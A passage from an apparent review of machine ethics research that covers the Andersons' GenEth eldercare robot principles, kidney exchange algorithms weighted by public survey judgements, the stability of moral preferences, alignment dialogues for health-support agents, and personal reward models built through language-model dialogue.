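A smaller principle, for deciding whether to notify an overseer, shows how the clauses balance a patient's health against her wishes. In an example from Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, notifying prevents one degree of harm and violates autonomy by one degree, which gives the row (1, −1). Saying nothing has the opposite effects, (−1, 1). The difference is (1 − (−1), −1 − 1) = (2, −2). The ethicist judges that preventing harm matters more here, so this difference becomes a positive example for notifying.

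The principle that GenEth learned in this domain also includes the benefit of the medicine. It favours notifying if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Notifying is at least one degree better at preventing harm.
- It is at least three degrees better in benefit.
- It is no more than one degree worse on harm, three degrees worse on benefit and one degree worse on autonomy.

Suppose the woman who likes beef stew refuses three medicines on different evenings. The numbers below are invented but stay within the ranges the Andersons use. Each row lists harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

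| Medicine | Notify | Say nothing | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify, to prevent harm |
| Mild sleeping aid | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Say nothing |
| Strong painkiller | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify, for the benefit |

With the sleeping aid, notifying meets none of the conditions. Reversing the difference gives (0, −2, 2) for saying nothing, which meets the last condition, so the robot respects her refusal.

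These degrees can also change during the evening. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes an earlier Nao prototype that raised or lowered its duty values as the hours passed. An overseer entered the time of each dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most good it could do, and how many hours each effect would take. In an imagined scenario, a resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this. By the time he ignores a second reminder, he will soon be in pain without the medicine, so the robot tells a nurse.

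### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by comparing them with the judgement of ethicists. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 percent) matched the program's. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

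This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 60 percent of the questions came from the cases on which GenEth had trained, and by design it reproduces the verdicts on those cases exactly. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, which puts their agreement at 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 percent.

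The training questions show whether other ethicists accept the verdicts that the project's ethicist helped to supply, but they can't show how well the principle handles a new situation. Anderson and Anderson also set no pass mark, requiring only that a "significant number" of answers match. They expect to improve the score by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features. That might remove misunderstandings, but it could also lead the ethicists towards the program's answers.

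The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the refusal. Anderson and Anderson find this reassuring, because they think nobody is likely to use an autonomous system for such a sensitive decision. But a robot makes much the same kind of decision when it warns a patient about refusing her medicine. The test also covered the principles for its four domains but left out the ten clauses that run the eldercare robot. And the ethicists judged written dilemmas, so the test didn't check whether a robot would assign the right integers in a patient's home.

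### Preferences that form a circle

Sorting works only if the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. A principle made of alternative lower bounds doesn't guarantee transitivity.

In a constructed example with two duties, one action beats another if its values minus the other's are at least (2, −3) or at least (−1, 1). The three actions are a = (2, 0), b = (0, 3) and c = (1, 2).

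- a − b = (2, −3), so a beats b.
- b − c = (−1, 1), so b beats c.
- c − a = (−1, 2), so c beats a.

None of these results holds in reverse, so there are no ties. If the robot compares a with b and then the winner with c, it chooses c. If it starts with b and c, it chooses a, and if it starts with c and a, it chooses b. The robot's treatment of its patient would therefore depend on the order in which a programmer happened to list the actions.

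The robot's published ten clauses allow such a cycle too. Imagine three actions that differ on only three duties:

| Action | Preventing harm | Autonomy | Preventing immobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let her rest | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Suggest a walk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insist on a walk | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Letting her rest ranks above suggesting a walk, because one clause allows a loss of one degree on immobility in return for preventing harm. Suggesting a walk ranks above insisting on one for the same reason. But insisting ranks above letting her rest, because another clause puts a gain of two degrees on immobility above any loss on harm or autonomy. The ranking is circular because each one-degree loss is acceptable but the combined two-degree loss is not. These rows are invented as well, and the robot's decision tree may never produce them together.

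A weighted sum can't rank actions in a cycle, because it gives each action a single number. The Andersons reject weighted sums because they had earlier proved that fixed weights can't capture how duties interact. The flexibility they gain by doing so makes cycles possible.

Both *GenEth* and the 2015 paper state that a principle can define a transitive relation over actions, but neither proves or checks this. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* calls it only a binary relation. Liao and colleagues deal with two actions that beat each other, but don't discuss longer cycles. They translate the clauses into arguments for and against each action, and prove that the actions that survive these arguments are the ones that sorting can put first. The proof assumes that the first action in the sorted list beats any action that beats it. This assumption is false in a three-way cycle,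 where none of the three actions would survive.

The ten clauses also have gaps. If one action does two more degrees of good than another but preserves one degree less autonomy, and they are otherwise equal, no clause ranks either above the other. An ordinary sorting routine would treat these unranked actions as equally good.

The robot can easily detect both problems while it is running. Six actions make only 15 pairs, so it could compare them all and look for an action that beats all the others. If there isn't one, it could ask the overseer, and an ethicist could later enter the case into GenEth.

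### Relying on the consensus of ethicists

The Andersons begin their argument for asking ethicists by claiming that disagreement in ethics gets more attention than it deserves, because people discuss hard dilemmas rather than settled ones. They expect agreement to be especially common about robots, since people can more easily agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. They say machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

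This policy has practical advantages. An auditor can trace a decision to the clause that produced it, and from there to the cases and the people who judged them. When ethicists disagree, GenEth can show whether they see different features in a case, assign those features different degrees, or weigh the duties differently. The method also needs few examples, which is useful because few cases have agreed verdicts. And a carer's impatience or a patient's bad mood can't quickly change the principle.

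The main objection is that the patient's own priorities count only through the autonomy duty. Any two patients who produce the same ten perceptions get the same rows. Notifying scores −2 on autonomy both for a patient who has asked the robot to call her daughter whenever she skips a tablet and for one who would find such a call humiliating. The earlier prototype used harms and benefits specific to the medicine, but the overseer entered them.

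Autonomy is also a weak duty in the ten clauses when harm is at stake. If two actions differ only in harm and autonomy, one degree of harm outweighs even the greatest possible loss of autonomy. Autonomy counts for more against doing good, since one degree of autonomy outweighs one degree of good. A patient who would accept some risk to be left alone cannot change the ranking of harm over autonomy. GenEth does allow an ethicist to add a feature for a patient's standing instructions, or to count following them as a commitment, but the ethicist would still decide how much the instructions weigh.

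People who live and work in elder care put autonomy higher, though not always first. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the groups interviewed agreed that a resident's autonomy should take priority over care if she refuses a therapy session. Every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate her before accepting the refusal. A relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." But when a robot might lead a resident somewhere that staff couldn't find her, one interviewee put safety first. These answers are compatible with the robot's clauses, which also let autonomy outweigh a small good but not a harm. They give less support to threatening to report someone, which goes beyond motivating them.

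Draper and Sorell (2014) offer a way to bring in the individual. After comparing a framework of six values for care robots with the views of potential users, they concluded that it needed putting into practice more than revising, and suggested an agreement between each user and the people who introduce the robot. Such an agreement could record before the robot arrives whom it may call and when. Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, doubt that there is one correct moral theory to build on, and draw their robot's cases from several. (Researchers have also asked the general public, as in work on allocating kidneys.)

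In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), some participants thought robots could give patients more independence, while others worried that relying on them would weaken professional expertise and limit human decision-making. One caregiver asked whether the manufacturer, the hospital, the managing therapist or the programmer would be liable if a robot malfunctioned and hurt a child. Better clauses wouldn't settle that question. The Andersons' audit trail would help to establish whether a harmful choice came from a sensor, an integer in the decision tree or an ethicist's verdict, but it wouldn't determine who has to pay.

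Companies may find written guidance easier to adopt than a learned principle. Berlinger et al. (2026) study a living document that Intuition Robotics, which makes a companion robot for people ageing alone, drafted for its own engineers and scientists. The document guides product development and publicly states the company's ethical commitments. The paper is partly an inside account, because two of its authors contributed to the documents it analyses. Written guidance can cover situations that nobody has described in terms of the seven duties, but developers have to interpret it, and a patient can't check their interpretation by subtracting one row from another.

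## A kidney exchange algorithm weighted by public judgements

The Andersons took their robot's priorities from ethicists. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) instead asked the public who should get a kidney when two people need it, a decision in which one patient's gain can be another's loss.

A kidney exchange helps patients who have found a willing donor but can't accept that donor's kidney, for example because their blood types are incompatible. Suppose Ana's husband can't donate to her but could donate to Ben, and Ben's sister could donate to Ana. The two pairs can swap donors, forming a cycle. In a longer cycle, each donor gives to the next patient, and the last donor gives to the first. Surgeons carry out the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has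 received a kidney. This usually limits a cycle to two, three or four pairs. Many exchanges also run chains, which start with a donor who has no patient in the exchange.

Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the best set of cycles in which no pair appears more than once. Once cycles can include three or more pairs, this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The algorithms therefore solve it as an integer program, a constraint problem much like the meal robot's.

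Most working exchanges also weight some transplants more heavily than others. In the US exchange, a committee sets the weights for factors such as whether the patient has previously donated an organ and which hospital registered the pair. Freedman and colleagues consider this process opaque and ad hoc, and wanted to show that a more systematic one was possible.

### Two solutions of equal size

Ana is a patient with type A blood, and her donor is her husband, who has type B. Two other patients, Ben and Carl, each have type B blood and a type A donor. Ben's donor is his sister.

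The exchange can arrange a swap between Ana and Ben or between Ana and Carl, but not both, because Ana's husband will give only one kidney. Either way, two patients get a transplant and one keeps waiting. An algorithm that only counts transplants scores both swaps equally, so the choice between Ben and Carl depends on incidental details of the software.

Suppose Ben is 70 and rarely drinks, while Carl is 30 and had five drinks a day before his diagnosis. Neither has any other major health problem. Freedman and colleagues wanted the exchange to break such ties as the public would.

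### From survey answers to scores

The researchers began by asking 100 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Respondents listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had used age as an example, which probably inflated its count. For health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, the counts were 53 and 5, and for general health 44 and 9. Dependents came a distant fourth, with 18 and 5, so the researchers kept only the top three.

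The researchers then gave each attribute two values, which makes eight possible patients. Each of 289 new participants saw all 28 pairs of these patients and chose who in each pair should receive a single kidney, giving 8,092 answers. The average respondent took seven minutes.

| Profile | Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
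| 1 | 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

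The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. It gives each profile i a score sᵢ and assumes that

P(i is preferred to j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A program finds the scores that best fit all the answers. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1. Carl has profile 2, which scores 0.103, and Ben has profile 5, which scores 0.070, so the model predicts that a randomly chosen respondent would pick Carl with probability 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60 percent.

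A score measures how reliably people choose a profile, not how much they value saving that patient. Profile 1 scores about four times as high as profile 3 because about four in five people would choose it over profile 3, but they may all think the difference between the two patients is small. Freedman and colleagues recognise this and say it isn't clear that an exchange should use weights proportional to the scores.

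They also fitted a simpler version of the model, in which each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed factor. Being 70 multiplies it by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29, so age matters most. (The published table seems to print these simpler scores beside the wrong profiles. They multiply out correctly only in the order of the profile numbers, from 1 to 8, but the rows follow the order of popularity. The simulations used the other set of scores, so the slip doesn't affect them.)

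### Using the scores only to break ties

The adapted algorithm solves the matching problem twice:

1. It counts every transplant as 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q.
2. It adds the condition that at least Q patients must receive a kidney, and finds the solution with the highest total score.

Let x_c be 1 if the exchange carries out cycle c and 0 if it doesn't, and let |c| be the number of patients in the cycle. The second step maximises Σ x_c × (the sum of the scores of the patients in c), subject to Σ x_c |c| ≥ Q and the rule that no pair can be in two cycles.

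In the example, Q is 2. If Ana has profile 1, the swap with Ben scores 1.000 + 0.070 = 1.070 and the swap with Carl scores 1.000 + 0.103 = 1.103, so Carl gets the kidney. Now suppose a fourth patient, Dora, joins with her donor, which makes possible a three-way cycle of Ana, Dora and Ben, but none that includes Carl. The algorithm will choose the three-way cycle whatever Dora's profile is, because three transplants always take priority over two. Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use the survey answers to choose between two patients and three, because the survey only asked people to choose between one patient and another.

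The size of the scores can still matter when two solutions differ by more than one patient. A patient with profile 1 and a patient with profile 8 total 1.003, while two patients with profile 3 total only 0.472. If the scores were evenly spaced, from 1 for the most popular profile down to 0.993 for the least, the totals would be 1.993 and 1.998, and the algorithm would choose the two patients with profile 3. Freedman and colleagues tried these evenly spaced scores and found that the algorithm matched each profile about as often as before. This is reassuring, since the order of the profiles is much easier to defend than the size of the gaps between them.

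The researchers tested the algorithm in a simulated exchange that matched patients daily for five years, and ran the simulation 20 times. Half of the planned transplants fell through, as many do in practice when late medical problems arise or a surgeon rejects the organ. The exchange found a match for about 61.7 percent of pairs with or without the scores. Every profile had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but using them led the exchange to match patients with profile 1 nearly twice as often as patients with profile 8.

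Ties were evidently common enough that using the survey answers to break them changed many patients' prospects. Nearly all of the change was among patient-donor pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood, whose chances were already poor, would lose the most.

Freedman and colleagues don't say whether this effect counts for or against using the scores. Using them causes almost no loss of transplants overall, and ties have to be broken somehow. But a lottery would also break ties, and would give Ben and Carl the same chance. The survey didn't let respondents choose a lottery. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) discusses other research in which people could choose to flip a coin between two patients, and some did so in nearly every kind of case.

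### One ranking for people who disagree

If the model is right, about 40 percent of respondents would give the kidney to Ben, but the algorithm gives it to Carl every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) makes this objection to the earlier method and proposes an algorithm that sometimes acts on the minority's view.

The program uses a model that economists developed to estimate demand for competing products. In this model, each person puts their own weights on youth, light drinking and good health, and these weights follow a normal distribution across the population. The program estimates the distribution's average and spread from the same 289 people's answers. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random from the distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The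 drawn weights represent those of a random member of the public and don't depend on the donor's own opinions.

This has an odd consequence, because Ana no longer has the same score in both swaps. Suppose the weights drawn for Ana's husband give Carl 0.6 and Ben 0.5. The weights drawn for Ben's sister give Ana 0.9, and those drawn for Carl's donor give her 0.7. The swap with Ben then scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and the swap with Carl scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Ben gets the kidney, although Carl scored higher in the only draw used to score them both.

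Freedman compared three algorithms in 50 simulated runs each. All three matched about 62 percent of patients. To measure how well the matches fitted people's preferences, Freedman recorded where each recipient's profile came in the ranking drawn for the donor, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median of the average ranks was 3.24 for the new algorithm, 3.66 for the one with a single set of scores, and 4.06 for the one that weighted everyone equally.

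The new algorithm had a built-in advantage on this measure, since it chose its matches using the same draws that determined the ranks. The effect on patients is better evidence. The algorithm with a single set of scores almost always found a match for patients with profile 1. The new one still favoured the popular profiles, but less strongly, so patients with unpopular profiles regained some of their chances. (Another way to preserve disagreement is to group people by value system and learn a separate set of priorities for each group.)

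Asking a language model instead of the public would make the problem worse. Dickerson and colleagues gave the same eight profiles to models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed with the 289 respondents about the top two and bottom two profiles, but many of them gave light drinking priority over youth. Each model's answers also varied far less than people's. In a separate set of 14 scenarios, about 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's. Training on 3,960 human decisions improved the accuracy of smaller models by up to about 20 percentage points. The trained models also learned to choose a coin flip, but they did so mostly in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

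### Whether people give the same answer twice

Both kidney algorithms rely on answers that each person gave in a single session. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether such answers stay the same over time. They asked people to complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of kidney patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their attributes shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated cases.

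When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. In the controversial cases of the second study, they gave it only 86 to 88 percent of the time. Even someone who answers at random can't score below 50 percent on this measure, so these figures make people seem more consistent than they were. Only 5 of the 52 people answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

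Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. They took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and when asked to confirm a choice, they changed it less than 2 percent of the time. Their answers varied most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. In the second study, two models of the same person gave the same answer on about 80 percent of all possible comparisons, and models of different people did so on 73 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, because even a simulated person who applied one fixed rule without error reached only 89 percent. Still, participants' judgements seem to have varied between sessions almost as much as they varied between people.

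If people waver at random, pooling their answers removes most of the problem, unless the public is almost evenly split. Suppose 60 percent of the public really favours Carl, and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 14 percent of the time. A survey would then find 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 57 percent, in favour of Carl. His lead shrinks but doesn't reverse, and only the order of the profiles mattered in the simulations. Wavering is a bigger problem for the algorithm that models disagreement, because a single session can't fully separate a lasting difference of opinion from a passing mood.

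Boerstler and colleagues mention another possible defence, that someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick either one on different days without changing their mind. They reply that the patients won't be indifferent. They conclude that a single survey may be enough where preferences are clear or where 80 to 90 percent stability will do, but that nobody should base kidney policy on a survey that didn't test for changes over time.

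*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time, much the same as in the earlier study. The researchers grouped participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to each session. Models trained on one person's choices made more mistakes for participants whose results were less stable. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as more time passed after training.

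Some of the more stable participants gradually based their choices on fewer attributes. They may have been getting tired, in which case the exchange should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about most, in which case it should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a record of choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

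### What a choice between two patients leaves out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) did ask for reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* They interviewed 20 members of the US public, who talked through three choices between kidney patients. Two of the choices came from the earlier study of stability, so the researchers knew those two were hard.

Many computer models of moral judgement are weighted sums. Some participants added up points in roughly this way, but ten participants used cut-offs or other rules that a plain sum can't express. One thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and so counted only whether a patient had children. Another became concerned about time on the waiting list at around five years, when the risk of death rises. Others ignored small differences, or cared about a patient's children only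 if they were young. One gave time on the waiting list more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

People also had different reasons for considering the same attribute. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. If Carl has given up alcohol for good, the risk to the kidney is a much weaker reason to count his drinking against him, but his responsibility for the illness is as strong a reason as before. If a survey records only "Ben over Carl", an exchange can't use it to work out which of these people would now change their answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same criticism of preferences in general.

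Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then decided that it was a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements.

The main set of kidney scores doesn't assume a weighted sum. It rates each of the eight profiles separately, so it can represent a view that drinking matters more in a young patient than in an old one. It can't represent anything between the two values of each attribute, such as a view that age matters only above 65. Adding more values soon makes separate scores impractical. Four attributes with three values each would give 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs, far too many for one person to compare. Researchers would then have to go back to a formula such as a weighted sum, with the problems that the interviews revealed.

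Keswani and colleagues suggest combining sums with rules, adding short interviews to surveys, and having citizens' assemblies discuss the policy before it is finalised. Seventeen of the 20 participants wanted cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight. One participant, however, liked the idea of leaving the calculation to a computer to "not have to feel regret or guilt about it".

A recent study of heart transplants partly supports the weighted sum. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) learned a weighted sum for each of 26 people and tested it on ten new questions per person. The sums predicted about 76 percent of the answers exactly. For the 13 people who had also explained their choices in writing, the study compared the sums with language models that could read the explanations. The sums were right 82.3 percent of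 the time and the best language model 79.2 percent, but this difference of about four answers out of 130 doesn't show that sums are better. The results suggest that a simple formula can predict people's choices fairly well even if they don't reason that way.

### Asking about results instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues make a more basic objection, arguing that surveys that compare patients confuse means with ends. These surveys ask people how to allocate each organ when they should ask what the whole system ought to achieve. The kidney simulation illustrates the problem, because respondents chose between two imaginary patients without being told that their answers would mostly affect people with type O blood. Some might have answered differently if they had known.

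For each question in the heart study, people compared two sets of results for the whole country. One set might have more years of life gained per heart, and the other a higher transplant rate for patients from poor areas. The program chose each question based on the previous answers and needed about 40 per person. On average, years of life gained received a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the distance a heart travels only 0.04.

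The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted total and tested it on US records from April to December 2019. It reached 95 percent of the score possible with perfect hindsight, while the current US policy reached 66 percent. The trained policy would be expected to do well on the score it was trained to maximise, but it also did better than the current policy on five of the six results separately, falling short only on distance. The weights come from 26 people in academic communities, so they are weak evidence of what the public wants.

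This approach would also suit a kidney exchange. The exchange could show people how often it would match older and younger patients of each blood type under several tie-breaking rules, including a lottery, and ask which results they prefer.

No working kidney exchange appears to use weights from a survey of the public. Freedman and colleagues describe their weights as a proof of concept and never proposed using them. They say that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should take part in any real version, and that whoever makes the judgements should be able to ask experts about matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer. The nearest real case is the US system for allocating lungs from deceased donors. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, it ranks patients by a weighted sum of their attributes, with weights based on stakeholders' judgements of each attribute's relative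 importance. US officials are considering a similar system for hearts.

Hospitals and patients will adapt to a system like this once it is in use. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 change to the US rules that gave higher priority to heart patients with a certain kind of pump. The share of transplant patients who had been on the pump then rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. There may have been good medical reasons for some of the increase, but the pump also carries risks. The kidney scores would create a similar temptation. Ben can't easily hide his age, but Carl could raise his score from 0.103 to 1 by telling the clinic that he hardly ever drank.

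## Support agents that ask users about their values

A man who wants to exercise more may still spend most of his evenings on the sofa. A program that used his choices to learn how much weight he gives each value, as INCA did with its users, would infer that he values rest and help him get more of it. If he skips a run, the program can't determine whether he has given up on running or just has a cold.

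*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) proposes that behaviour support agents, which help people with things like diet, exercise and medication, should hold an "alignment dialogue" with their users when their support no longer fits. Users can state goals or values that a program would struggle to infer from their movements, and the agent can explain its advice in the same terms. Chen and colleagues also hope that an open conversation will be less manipulative. They cite Marijn Sax's warning that the techniques health apps use to personalise support can also steer users towards the provider's ends.

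### Repairing the agent's picture of its user

The agent keeps a user model, an explicit record of the user's goals and activities and the values that each activity promotes or harms. This resembles the meal robot's goal-plan tree, but the user, rather than the designers, can provide the information in words.

A dialogue has up to three stages:

1. Either side starts it. The agent may do so when the user ignores its advice or does something unexpected, or at a regular check-in.
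2. They discuss the support itself. The agent may reschedule or change the plan, or try to persuade the user to stick to it. The dialogue can end here.
3. If the problem seems to lie deeper, the agent asks about the user's motives and values, and updates the user model if necessary.

In one example, a user called John says he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He hasn't, but he wants more variety, so he asks the agent to add swimming and make its suggestions less predictable. An agent that had only watched him skip his runs might have sent him more reminders to run.

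The agent also has to find out why it made a mistake. Its reasoning may be faulty, its user model may have been wrong from the start, or the user's circumstances, mood, health or goals may have changed. The agent should make a one-time exception for a birthday party, but permanently update its user model if the user has a new goal.

Chen and colleagues borrow the idea of a shared mental model from research on human teams, which found that people work together better when their understandings of the task overlap. The agent can't directly observe how John sees himself, so it has to ask him. One of their scenarios shows why this matters even when the agent's suggestion is right. The agent suggests that John cycle to work for his health. He does, but to help the environment. If an electric bus started running past his door, he might well take it, and the agent couldn't explain why he had stopped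 cycling.

A dialogue lets John and the agent discuss whether the agent should serve what he wants this evening or what he wants in the long run, but it doesn't settle the question. If John says "leave me alone" every evening for a month, the designer still has to decide how often the agent should raise the subject.

### What people thought of being asked

*Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) reports the first user study, which consisted of two online focus groups with 13 adults (average age 26). Participants read six scenarios in which an agent's support went wrong for John, each followed by one or two versions of the conversation between them. They then discussed which versions they preferred. In some versions the agent accepted John's first answer, such as that it was raining, while in others it kept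 asking until it reached a value, such as comfort.

Most participants disliked the probing. They found it annoying or thought it missed the point, even when they understood its purpose. When the agent acknowledged John's values, it came across as sarcastic or passive-aggressive. One participant said a version of the dialogue "just gives me guilt, like 'oh is health more important than your comfort?'" Participants preferred an agent that suggested an alternative, such as moving the session to another day. They disagreed about tone, and one wanted to choose between a tough trainer and an empathetic one.

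Many users asked why the system couldn't just learn from their behaviour automatically. Chen and colleagues suspect that users face a trade-off, because they want accurate support, little effort and no tracking, but an agent can hardly offer all three.

These were young people reading someone else's conversation, so their irritation may not predict how users would react to their own conversations. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports a larger experiment in which 234 people talked to a simple scripted agent about their own health goals. Each person named three situations in which they might not keep to a goal, and the agent asked about one of them in one of three styles. In the exploratory style, it relied on open questions like "Why is it important to you?" In the focused style, it asked in turn about social factors, circumstances and personal values.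 In the third style, it asked the same questions as multiple choice.

| Style | Pride in oneself (out of 5) | Quality of the dialogue (out of 7) | Completeness of the reasons recorded (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2.57 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Focused | 2.89 | 4.37 | 4.17 |
| Multiple choice | 2.90 | 4.41 | 3.78 |

The exploratory style did significantly worse than the focused one on pride and dialogue quality, and multiple choice did significantly worse on completeness. Chen had expected the open questions to cause more shame and guilt, but the style made no significant difference to either, perhaps because people were describing lapses they expected rather than ones they had just committed. Someone who has just skipped the gym for the third time this week could react to the same question quite differently.

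The dialogues weren't very good at finding values. When the agent asked directly which personal values had contributed to a choice, only about 15 percent of the answers contained a value that the person hadn't already mentioned. For the question "Why is it important to you?", the figure was 14 percent. Some people may have stated their values earlier in the conversation, but an agent can't count on learning a user's values by asking once.

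The thesis also presents a prototype that turns a user's answers into structured facts and combines them with medical knowledge. If exercise would help, the prototype can recommend the gym or a walk with friends, depending on what the user has said.

### Turning a vague value into a personal reward

People may struggle to state a value because they haven't worked out what it means in a particular case. Nearly everyone wants a household robot to be respectful, but few could say in advance what that requires. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) uses a language model to help a person work out the details and produce a personal reward model, a program that predicts whether that person would approve of an agent's behaviour. The usual method trains one reward model on feedback from many people and so tends to lose minority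 views, much as the single kidney ranking did.

Their main example is a game on a six-by-six grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to one agent. The user watches short clips of a blue agent that can move around, pick apples and collect litter. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The user names a value, such as respect.
2. The program sorts a pool of over a thousand clips into groups of similar ones and shows the user the most typical clip from each group.
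3. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.
4. A language model reads these explanations beside text versions of the clips. It guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others. It might guess that the agent should stay in its own orchard, and ask whether picking up litter or stealing apples matters too.
5. The user replies, and can explain the first clips again if their view has changed.
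6. The language model judges a second pool of clips, and the user explains the one it is least sure about. This step repeats until the model is sure enough about all of them.

To measure how unsure it is, the program compares the probabilities that the language model gives to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful":

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, so the clip is worth asking about, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.02.

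The finished reward model is the language model together with the whole conversation. For a new clip, it gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable word and 0 otherwise. Because it reads the entire clip, it can apply standards that depend on the order of events, which an ordinary reward function can't easily express. Some participants, for example, cared whether the agent collected litter before taking apples, or entered an orchard while its owner was away. However, users can't work out how the model will judge the next clip by rereading the conversation, whereas an auditor can predict the eldercare robot's judgments from its clauses.

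### How accurate the personal rewards were

A later version of the paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), reports two studies at the University of Waterloo. In the first, 21 people defined respect in the orchard game. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm somebody, using scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. To keep the sessions short, the researchers allowed only one round of reconsideration and one round of questions about uncertain clips. Everyone then labelled the same 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of them as the test.

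The researchers compared the method with the same kind of language model without the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 of each person's labels.

| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
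| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of answer equally, so guessing scores 50 percent.)

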